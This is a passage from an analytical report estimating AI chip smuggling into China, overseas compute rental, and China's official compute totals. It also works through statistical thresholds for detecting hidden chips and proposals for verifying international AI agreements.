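The next step is to allow for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI does this with a simulation, but a simpler calculation shows what drives the result. Its assumptions for the two big cases work out, at their midpoints, to three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reaching China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts this by roughly a fifth for inaccurate reporting, leaving 153,000. The total then depends on how much smuggling comes to light:

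| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate explains nearly all of the range's width. Epoch AI's middle value for that rate, 25%, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI expects detection to be higher than in some other illegal trades, since catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments. That is plausible, but the rate is a guess. The report also gives two different upper limits for it, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. Using 60% would raise the lowest total in the table to about 255,000.

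The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers handling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would bring the total to about 146,000. The highest figure for sales per seller is nearly 60 times the lowest, so this method is no more precise than the other. For both years together, it gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

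Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. Low draws from one often offset high draws from the other, so the combined range is narrower than either range alone. This narrowing assumes that the errors are independent, but several cases appear on both lists. Press reports of servers on sale in China may also describe some of the same shipments as the Supermicro indictment. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

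### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia servers in South-East Asia, is a rare case where imports can be compared with an inventory. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inspected its sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is 37% of the imports. Installing new chips usually takes a few months, but that delay would explain only a much smaller gap unless Megaspeed had received a very large delivery just before the inspection.

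According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the gap came from chips in storage. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. But Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

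Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one". On 1 December he told House members he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to a committee statement quoted in Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026). A chief executive may well not remember one customer's total, so his answer doesn't show the count was wrong. Nvidia could settle much of the dispute by publishing the number of chips it found at each site.

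The answer also affects the national estimate. In its April 2026 estimate, Epoch AI allowed for anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips having reached China. In the simplified calculation above, with a 25% detection rate, the total would be about 430,000 H100e if none had and 790,000 if all had. The dispute over one company's inventory can change the estimate by more than 350,000 H100e because the method assumes three undetected chips for every detected one.

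### The Supermicro case and other evidence

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with routing $2.5 billion of its servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and Gerut reports that prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the total, reached China, but it says that "most" of the servers went there.

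Electricity provides some independent evidence. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received roughly $2.5 billion or more of the servers, which Grunewald says would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand as a whole has only a few hundred megawatts. Most of the servers were therefore probably not running in Thailand, though this doesn't show whether they were in China or in a warehouse.

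The Thai case also shows why smuggling can distort a transit country's balance more than China's. If all 141,000 H100e went to China, they would be about 7% of the roughly 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025. In a transit country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centres, the same chips could make up a large part of the expected stock, and nearly all of them would be missing from an honest declaration.

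A newer allegation is larger than all of Epoch AI's cases combined. According to Grunewald, two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The implied price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible. But the claim rests on two unnamed sources, and nobody has established how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

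Public documents that name the chips give much smaller numbers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would have contained about 440 chips. The two sets of records together cover roughly 500 chips, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. They are good evidence that smuggling happens, but they are of little use for estimating how much.

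### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China in breach of US rules, but its CEO, Jensen Huang, changed that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. He also said Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and that Nvidia had put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

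Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also said Nvidia was strengthening its safeguards. His admission makes an estimate of zero very hard to defend, but it doesn't help in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Nvidia has also argued that diverted chips are of limited use. A spokesperson told Gerut that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that diversion is "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. If so, smuggled chips may do less computing than their H100e figure implies, but they would still belong in the chip balance, which measures capacity. Chinese buyers evidently expect to get good use from them. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier,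 according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

### H200s in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters for the same report that about 600,000 H200s (600,000 H100e) were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. This stockpile is almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. The United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, but the Chinese government has not approved large-scale imports because it is reluctant to depend more on US technology.

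The number of chips China appears to have depends heavily on which stage of this process an analyst counts:

| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US approval for sale to Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | House committee records; includes AMD chips |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | Two people who spoke to Reuters |
| Possible total of Beijing's import approvals | fewer than 200,000 | A July report by The Information |
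| H200s that have entered mainland China | about 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |

Crawford (2026) points out in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* that no public account shows how many of the 879,000 chips arrived. An analyst who counted every approval as a delivery would get a figure more than 20 times Grunewald's estimate for the mainland.

A chip balance that treats Hong Kong as part of China should record the stockpile as both 600,000 H100e of imports and 600,000 H100e of additions to warehouses, which cancel out. If the compilers recorded the imports but missed the warehouses, they would overstate China's working stock by 600,000 H100e, or about 30% of what it had at the end of 2025. A balance that covered only the mainland wouldn't include the chips until they crossed the customs border between Hong Kong and the mainland.

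Ownership also affects which records include these chips. Some of the 700,000 or so H200s that Nvidia reportedly had not sold by the end of 2025 may now be in Hong Kong. Reuters doesn't say who owns the stockpile. A count based on Nvidia's revenue already includes the chips if Chinese companies have bought them, but not yet if Nvidia still owns them.

Some of the chips in Hong Kong may not stay in storage. The Standard cites a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators have told companies they can ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. The companies could then use the chips remotely from the mainland without shipping them again. If an H200 needs about as much power as an H100, running all 600,000 would take roughly 870 megawatts, including servers and networking. That would be hard to hide in a single city, so electricity use could show whether a large part of the stockpile was in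 use.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie considers the evidence for this kind of rental solid, and thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the United States, though there is much less information about that. Before November 2026, renting to Chinese companies was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. That condition can be hard to check. For example, C4ADS found that some of the ultimate owners of Megaspeed, which rented servers to Alibaba, may have ties to China.

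The May 2026 analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a very broad range, from Chinese companies' known rentals to all the cloud capacity that could be available for commercial rent. Its best guess is around 670,000, apparently in H100e, if press reports are accurate. This is close to Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips, but the similarity is a coincidence. The analysis also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that puts remote access at about 1 million H100e.

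ChinaTalk includes these rented chips in its estimate of China's total compute, 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). That estimate is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that about 2 million H100e are physically in China.

Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. Other published figures give a rough check. Subtracting Epoch AI's median for smuggling from 2 million H100e leaves about 1.34 million that China made or imported legally. The share then depends on the estimates of smuggling and rental:

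| Smuggled (H100e) | Rented abroad (H100e) | Combined share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 670,000 | 42% |
| 660,000 | 670,000 | 50% |
| 660,000 | 1,000,000 | 55% |
| 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 66% |

"Almost half" is a reasonable summary of the middle of these figures, but the smuggling estimates stop at the end of 2025 and the rental estimates are from 2026. Adding Huawei's expected 2026 output of about 880,000 H100e to the 50% case would lower the share to 37%, if smuggling and rental did not also grow.

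A declaration of the chips inside China should include only the smuggled part of Grunewald's figure. If Chinese companies instead declared all the chips they used, the 670,000 H100e they rented would make their total about a third higher than an accurate count of the chips in China.

Even the US government seems to have lacked a good count of rentals for most of 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a forecast that Chinese companies' remote access will rise from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

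### The US licence rule of November 2026

That forecast dates from October, before the United States restricted such rentals. Crawford reports that on 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced licence requirements for certain advanced chips and for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Nvidia has also been tightening its terms. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers at Nvidia's cloud partners.

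Licence applications could show the US government which companies are using chips located in another country, which sales and customs records don't show. The public may never see that information, and it wouldn't cover rentals too small to need a licence. Shipping records also can't be used to check compliance with Nvidia's quota, because a data centre in Malaysia imports the same servers whether Chinese customers use 49% of them or all of them.

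The rule may also push some Chinese companies back towards smuggling. Epoch AI thinks tighter export controls partly caused the rise in smuggling between 2024 and 2025. If companies that lose access to rented chips buy smuggled ones instead, Chinese use of foreign chips might change little, but the import records of the countries that now host the rented chips would become less reliable.

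## How large the gaps are and when a gap means something

Most AI chips are in buildings that have not been publicly identified. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 systems, mostly from company announcements, the Top500 supercomputer ranking, and records of which machines trained well-known models. They compared the systems' total performance with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that their list held only 10% to 20% of existing capacity.

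A gap of 80% to 90% would be alarming in a declaration, but this list contains only what owners chose to publicise, and Google, for instance, says very little about where its TPUs are. The list also leaves out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new site needed roughly 2,000 similar chips to qualify. The list did better on the machines a regulator would care about most, since it included about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

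Gaps can also come from bookkeeping errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data on who owns the world's AI chips. It calculates an "Other" category by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total, but it did not correctly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips, so the database counted them twice. The error added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

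The correction brought the ownership total back into line with Epoch AI's sales total. Comparing the two is a good way to catch a mistake like this, much as the reference approach caught Ukraine's. But the comparison can't show that the sales total is right, because the ownership estimates are based on it.

### Two counts of China's compute

ChinaTalk estimated the compute available to Chinese companies twice, once from chips and once from workloads. The two analysts didn't share their results until both had finished. The supply-side count by ChinaTalk has these parts:

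| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The companion article quotes this total as about 2.7 million. Its own demand-side estimate is 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk reached as follows:

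| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips needed to run all AI services around the clock | 237,000 |
| Divided by 55%, because chips serving users are often idle | 431,000 |
| Plus chips for training | 128,000 |
| Smallest stock that could do the work | 558,000 |
| Divided by 20%, the assumed share of the whole fleet in use | 2.8 million |

The training figure starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raised this by half because Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute, then scaled it up to 298 million H100e-hours a year for all of China. It assumed that training clusters run four months a year at 80% utilisation.

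The last step multiplies everything by five on thin evidence. ChinaTalk bases the 20% figure on conversations and a range others have proposed. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million H100e, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. Any value between about 12% and 31% would have put the demand estimate inside the supply count's range. That covers nearly every value ChinaTalk considers plausible, so the two estimates were almost certain to agree.

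Such close agreement is probably luck. If both 90% ranges were well calibrated and the two methods were unbiased and fully independent, their estimates would fall within 4% of each other only about one time in 15.

The demand calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk divides 558,000 by 20%, which it describes as the share of China's chips operating at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes an allowance for idle chips. Using only the chips operating at a given moment, 237,000 for services plus an average of about 34,000 for training, gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

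The two totals also may not cover the same chips. The 20% allows for chips that China has bought but not yet installed, which suggests that the demand estimate counts purchased chips. But more than a third of the supply total is rented. Without the rented chips, the supply total is 1.8 million H100e, and the demand estimate exceeds it by more than 50%.

The two counts use different evidence. One relies on company filings and smuggling cases, and the other on user numbers and training runs. The 20% is again the weak point, because the people ChinaTalk consulted may have formed their view by comparing known workloads with an estimate of China's chips. The demand estimate would then already include a supply estimate, and the two counts would not be fully independent.

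The industry ministry put the utilisation rate for computing facilities nationwide at 71.4% in mid-2026, according to 闫 (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*. Using that rate would cut the demand estimate to about 780,000 H100e. But the rate covers ordinary servers too, and a data centre may well count rented capacity as used even when no program is running on it. The demand estimate is compatible with a supply of 2 million to 3 million H100e, but also with quite different numbers.

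### China's official total

The Chinese government's figures allow a more direct comparison. At the end of September 2026, the country had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity, 146% more than a year earlier, according to a ministry briefing reported in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The briefing gave no number format, and the conversion depends on it, because an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones:

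2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.62 million H100e, if the total is in 16-bit operations

2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.31 million H100e, if it is in 8-bit operations

The total is probably in 16-bit operations. China's National Data Administration gave a figure for the end of 2025 that it explicitly labelled as 16-bit, as Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported. The ministry's later figures, including one from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), continue smoothly from it:

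| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | If 16-bit (H100e) | If 8-bit (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | labelled 16-bit |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 0.95 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 1.31 million |

Most AI chips are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so dividing a 16-bit total by the H100's 16-bit speed approximates H100e fairly well. An analyst who mistook the September total for an 8-bit figure would conclude that China had about 700,000 fewer H100e than Epoch AI's estimates imply it had nine months earlier. This false gap would be slightly larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

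Older official figures are even easier to misread. For 2024, 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, a national survey, attributed 90 of China's 280 EFLOPS to AI computing. But 国家数据局's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives the 280 in 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly than 16-bit ones. Comparing the 90 with the next year's 1,590 would suggest almost 18-fold growth. A report by 谷 cites a different estimate for 2024, 725 EFLOPS, from the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. That is eight times the official figure, but growth from 725 to 1,590 would be 2.2-fold, close to the recent official pace, so IDC and Inspur were probably using 16-bit operations.

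In the official series, growth of 146% implies a total of about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, so capacity must have risen by 51% in the last quarter of that year. It has risen by only 16% to 19% in each quarter since. Data centres may have installed unusually many chips that quarter, or the two agencies may define the total differently.

At the end of 2025, the official total of 1.61 million H100e was about 20% below the 2 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply. A three-month delay between delivery and installation would account for the gap. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, about a fifth of it arrived in the last three months, so 1.6 million would have been running. ChinaTalk's count, which excludes rented chips, is 1.8 million, closer to the official total even without allowing for a delay.

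This result is reassuring but weak. Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone puts China's chips at between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100e, or between 1.3 million and 2.4 million after allowing for the delay. If the official total left out smuggled chips, it should have been only about 1.1 million. Perhaps data centres report all their capacity regardless of how they got it. The official total may also include chips that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as the 160,000 or so H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers other than Huawei and Cambricon.

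The increase during 2026 makes a cleaner test, since it doesn't depend on how many chips China had at the start. Using estimates from earlier sections, the known sources for January to September come to:

| Source | Assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Three-quarters of its expected 2026 output | 660,000 |
| Cambricon | Three-quarters of its target of 500,000 chips | 100,000 |
| Nvidia H200s | Those thought to have reached the mainland | 40,000 |
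| Smuggling | Same pace as Epoch AI's median for 2025 | 360,000 |
| Total | | 1,160,000 |
| Official increase | 16-bit | 1,010,000 |

The sources exceed the official increase by about 15%. Smuggling could make that gap disappear or grow much larger, because Epoch AI's range for 2025 implies anywhere from 140,000 to almost 1 million smuggled H100e over nine months. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the government is declaring too little, but it could miss an omission of several hundred thousand H100e.

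An inspector would want a breakdown by site. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Together, those facilities must hold more than 520,000 chips, and there would be few enough of them to visit.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide when a gap in an account deserves attention. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, works with a balance much like the one for chips:

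Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The balance is rarely zero, even when a plant's operator is honest, because measuring instruments are imperfect and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare the balance with its standard error, which is the typical size of the errors in the account. If the operator is honest, the balance will be within one standard error of zero about two-thirds of the time.

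They also need to know how much missing material would matter. For plutonium, the agency uses 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. That is accurate by most standards, but enough plutonium for several bombs could go missing and the balance would still look normal.

In a chip balance, declared compute takes the place of the closing inventory. The amount that matters depends on the rule, and might be the size of a leading training cluster or, under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, as little as 16 H100e.

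### Testing the invented country

The country in the worked example had an expected stock of 1.4 million H100e and declared 1.25 million. To judge the gap of 150,000, a checker needs a standard error for each term. The table assumes fairly poor records in one case and audited ones in the other, with all quantities in thousands of H100e:

| Term | Amount | Error, poor records | Error, audited records |
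|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 15% = 150 | 2% = 20 |
| Production | 200 | 30% = 60 | 2% = 4 |
| Imports | 300 | 20% = 60 | 2% = 6 |
| Exports | 20 | 50% = 10 | 2% = 0.4 |
| Additions to warehouses | 50 | 50% = 25 | 5% = 2.5 |
| Retirements | 30 | 50% = 15 | 10% = 3 |
| Combined | | 175 | 22 |

The percentages are invented, but those for poor records are realistic. Epoch AI's typical 90% range, a factor of 1.5 either way, corresponds to a standard error of about 25%.

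Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(150² + 60² + 60² + 10² + 25² + 15²) ≈ 175

With poor records, the gap is less than one standard error. An honest country would show a gap at least this large about 20% of the time, so the gap does not prove that the country's declaration is false.

To use the balance as a test, the checker has to choose how often to accuse honest countries. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm should go off when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is 288,000 H100e here. But a country that hides exactly 288,000 H100e will escape half the time, because random errors will push its measured gap below the line as often as above it. To catch 95% of cheats, the hidden amount has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

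Detection threshold = 3.29 × standard error

With poor records, that is 576,000 H100e, or 41% of the expected stock. If the country were hiding 150,000 H100e, the alarm would go off only about 22% of the time.

Most of the error comes from the opening stock. Halving the production error barely helps, while an audit of the opening stock alone nearly halves the threshold:

| Records | Standard error (H100e) | Alarm line (H100e) | Detection threshold (H100e) |
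|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 175,000 | 288,000 | 576,000 |
| Poor, but production error halved | 167,000 | 275,000 | 550,000 |
| Poor, but opening stock known to 2% | 92,000 | 152,000 | 304,000 |
| All audited | 22,000 | 36,000 | 71,000 |

With audited records, the gap of 150,000 H100e is about seven standard errors, too large to be due to chance. It isn't yet evidence of concealment, because the roughly 125,000 H100e that arrived in the last three months may still be awaiting installation. Subtracting those leaves a gap of 25,000, which is below the alarm line.

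That adjustment adds its own error. If the checker's estimate of the installation delay is uncertain by a month, the expected stock in service is uncertain by about 42,000 H100e, almost twice the combined error of the audited records. The detection threshold would then rise from 71,000 to about 155,000 H100e. Once the chip counts are reliable, the most valuable records to audit are the dates when chips start running.

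The same test works on Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's compute, one based on electrical power and the other on cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the estimates differ by 122,000 H100e. The published ranges imply a combined standard error of about 158,000, so the two are consistent. For the end of 2025, they differ by 100,000, with a standard error of around 480,000. The 2025 comparison could reliably detect only a discrepancy of at least 1.6 million H100e, which is nearly OpenAI's whole fleet.

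Megaspeed's gap was smaller, at about 50,000 chips, but much harder to explain by chance. If the import total and Nvidia's count each had a standard error of 5%, the gap would be about six standard errors. The dispute over Megaspeed is therefore about where the chips went, which better statistics won't settle.

### What the thresholds mean in data centres

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds an estimated 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre, so Colossus 2 must hold roughly 1.2 million. If the invented country tried to hide a site of one of these sizes, the balance would perform as follows:

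| Site or cluster | H100e | Reliably detected with poor records? | With audited records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 | No | No |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | No | Yes |
| Meta's cluster of late 2024 | 100,000 | No | Yes |
| Colossus in March 2025 | 200,000 | No | Yes |
| Amazon's Indiana campus, end of 2025 | 470,000 | No | Yes |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | Yes | Yes |

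With poor records, the country could hide three sites the size of Horinger and still pass the check about 60% of the time. With audited records, even one hidden site would probably trigger the alarm if the checker knew the installation dates well.

A stock of 71,000 H100e, just under the audited threshold, could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation, five times the total used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A stock of 576,000 H100e, just under the other threshold, could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ in the same time at the same utilisation.

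The thresholds are also much higher for countries with more chips, because the errors are percentages. The United States had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, if 72% of the chips sold worldwide were there. If its relative errors were the same as the invented country's, its detection threshold would be nearly 6 million H100e with poor records and about 730,000 with audited ones, so a secret cluster half the size of Colossus 2 could go undetected even with audited records.

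Growth won't change this much for the very largest clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, about the same rate as recent chip sales, so a detection threshold that is a fixed share of the stock should grow about as fast as they do. But a legal limit set at a fixed number of chips or operations will get steadily harder to check this way.

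### Errors that several terms share

All these thresholds assume that the errors in different terms are independent, but often they aren't. If the checker overestimates the speed of the country's most common chip, for example, the opening stock, production and imports will all be too high, and the errors don't cancel. If the errors in those three terms were entirely shared, they would add up to 270,000 H100e instead of combining to about 172,000. The detection threshold would rise from 576,000 to about 894,000, nearly two-thirds of the expected stock.

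Averaging more estimates doesn't remove an error they share. If 12 analysts each have an independent error of 20%, the average of their estimates will have an error of about 6%. If the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.5, because they rely on the same prices or the same industry contacts, the average will still be off by about 15%. A thousand more such analysts would only reduce the error to 14%.

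Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.7 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025. Its 90% range for the total is 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e, assuming the errors in the two estimates are independent. If both estimates were wrong in the same direction, because Epoch AI had misjudged Google's overall spending on chips, the range would be about 4.0 million to 6.1 million. The range could also be narrower than published, because Google may buy fewer Nvidia chips when it buys more TPUs. An overestimate of one would then tend to come with an underestimate of the other. Epoch AI mentions both possibilities and calls independence a simplification.

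A wrong assumption can cause a larger error than these calculations allow for, and repeating the calculation with the same assumption won't reduce it. Epoch AI overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, probably mainly because of a wrong assumption about how many were outside two large sites.

Shared errors do cancel when a checker subtracts one year's gap from the next year's. The invented country's opening stock may be too high by 150,000 H100e, but the same error is in both gaps, so it doesn't affect the change between them. Only the errors in the year's production, trade, storage and retirements remain. With poor records, the detection threshold for capacity hidden during the year is about 297,000 H100e, roughly half the threshold for the total. With audited records it is about 27,000, again if the installation dates are known. This comparison would not reveal chips hidden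 before the first account, because they would add the same amount to the gap every year.

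## Whether chip accounts could serve as a formal check

Outsiders who count AI chips today depend on what companies publish and what journalists uncover. A formal check would need a treaty or a law that obliges companies to hand over their records and gives someone the authority to investigate a gap. The case for it depends on five claims:

1. Few firms can make AI chips, so inspectors can watch the output.
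2. The records of who has the chips are complete.
3. Someone would notice secret production.
4. Whoever keeps the records is independent of whoever makes the declaration.
5. Chip holdings track AI development closely enough to matter.

### What the proposals would require

The most complete legal text is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, listing their type, quantity, location and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the coalition's technical body would have to approve the transfer.

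A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. This rule would fix a weakness in the chip balance, since usually only the owner knows how many chips have gone out of use.

Each country's authorities would look for chips missing from the registers by tracing several years of sales through the records of chip designers, server makers and distributors. Foreign inspectors would spot-check those records. For new chips, monitors would start at the factories that make the memory and the logic dies, and follow each chip through testing, packaging, assembly and installation in a declared facility.

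*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes random checks instead of approval for every transfer. Inspectors would confirm the owner and location of a sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, using site visits, identifiers that are hard to fake, and perhaps video cameras. People with only a few chips could be exempt.

Some methods don't need the suspected country's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that customs analysts look for regions importing far more GPUs than their declared data centres need. Banks would report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and investigators would compare those reports with customs data. Both ideas have precedents in US programmes. The State Department checks buyers of exported defence equipment before and after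 shipment, and banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. One such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

| Method | Data it needs | Who could compel it | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing sales records | Several years of sales by designers, server makers and distributors | Each firm's own government | Smuggling, resale through firms outside the agreement |
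| Factory monitoring | Counts of dies, memory, packages and servers at each plant | The plant's host government, under a treaty | An undeclared plant |
| Random chain-of-custody checks | A register of chips, and access to the chosen ones | The government where the chips are, under a treaty, or the exporting country as a condition of sale | Chips that never enter the register |
| Customs analysis | Import and export declarations | Any government, from its own traders | Making chips at home, using older chips |
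| Financial intelligence | Reports of large hardware purchases | Any government, from the banks it regulates | Shell companies |

Governments can compel only firms within their reach, so checking the most important factories would depend on Taiwan's cooperation. Because its status is disputed, Taiwan would find it hard to sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

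### Watching the factories

Inspectors have watched sensitive factories before. The 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at plants that had made them. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor this way because their function isn't obvious from the outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could at least work out an upper limit on a plant's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines.

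Such a limit would be loose, and even with an exact count of wafers, a factory could cheat by reporting working dies as defective. For example, 10,000 wafers with 63 dies each hold 630,000 dies. If 70% of them work but the factory reports 60%, it hides 63,000 good dies, enough to begin assembling 31,500 chips with two dies each. Monitors would have to watch the testing, or count every rejected die as working until they saw it destroyed.

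TSMC and its customers would object to this, because it would expose their yields and order volumes. The problem is smaller for registers of finished chips. Baker and colleagues consider ownership data much less sensitive than data about what the chips are doing, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They also describe a way to sample confidential AI usage data that might work for a register. The company gives inspectors a short code computed from each record, the inspectors choose codes without seeing the records, and the company reveals only the records that match those codes. This method wouldn't hide the yield from someone beside the testing line, though the rules could forbid inspectors from passing it on.

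China's separate supply chain is a bigger obstacle. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, and China has no obligation to let anyone verify the figure. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would make China a founding member and halt AI chip production at any plant that monitors couldn't cover. The treaty notes for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* go further and suggest banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. Even under a ban, inspectors would have to visit chip plants to confirm that they weren't making AI chips.

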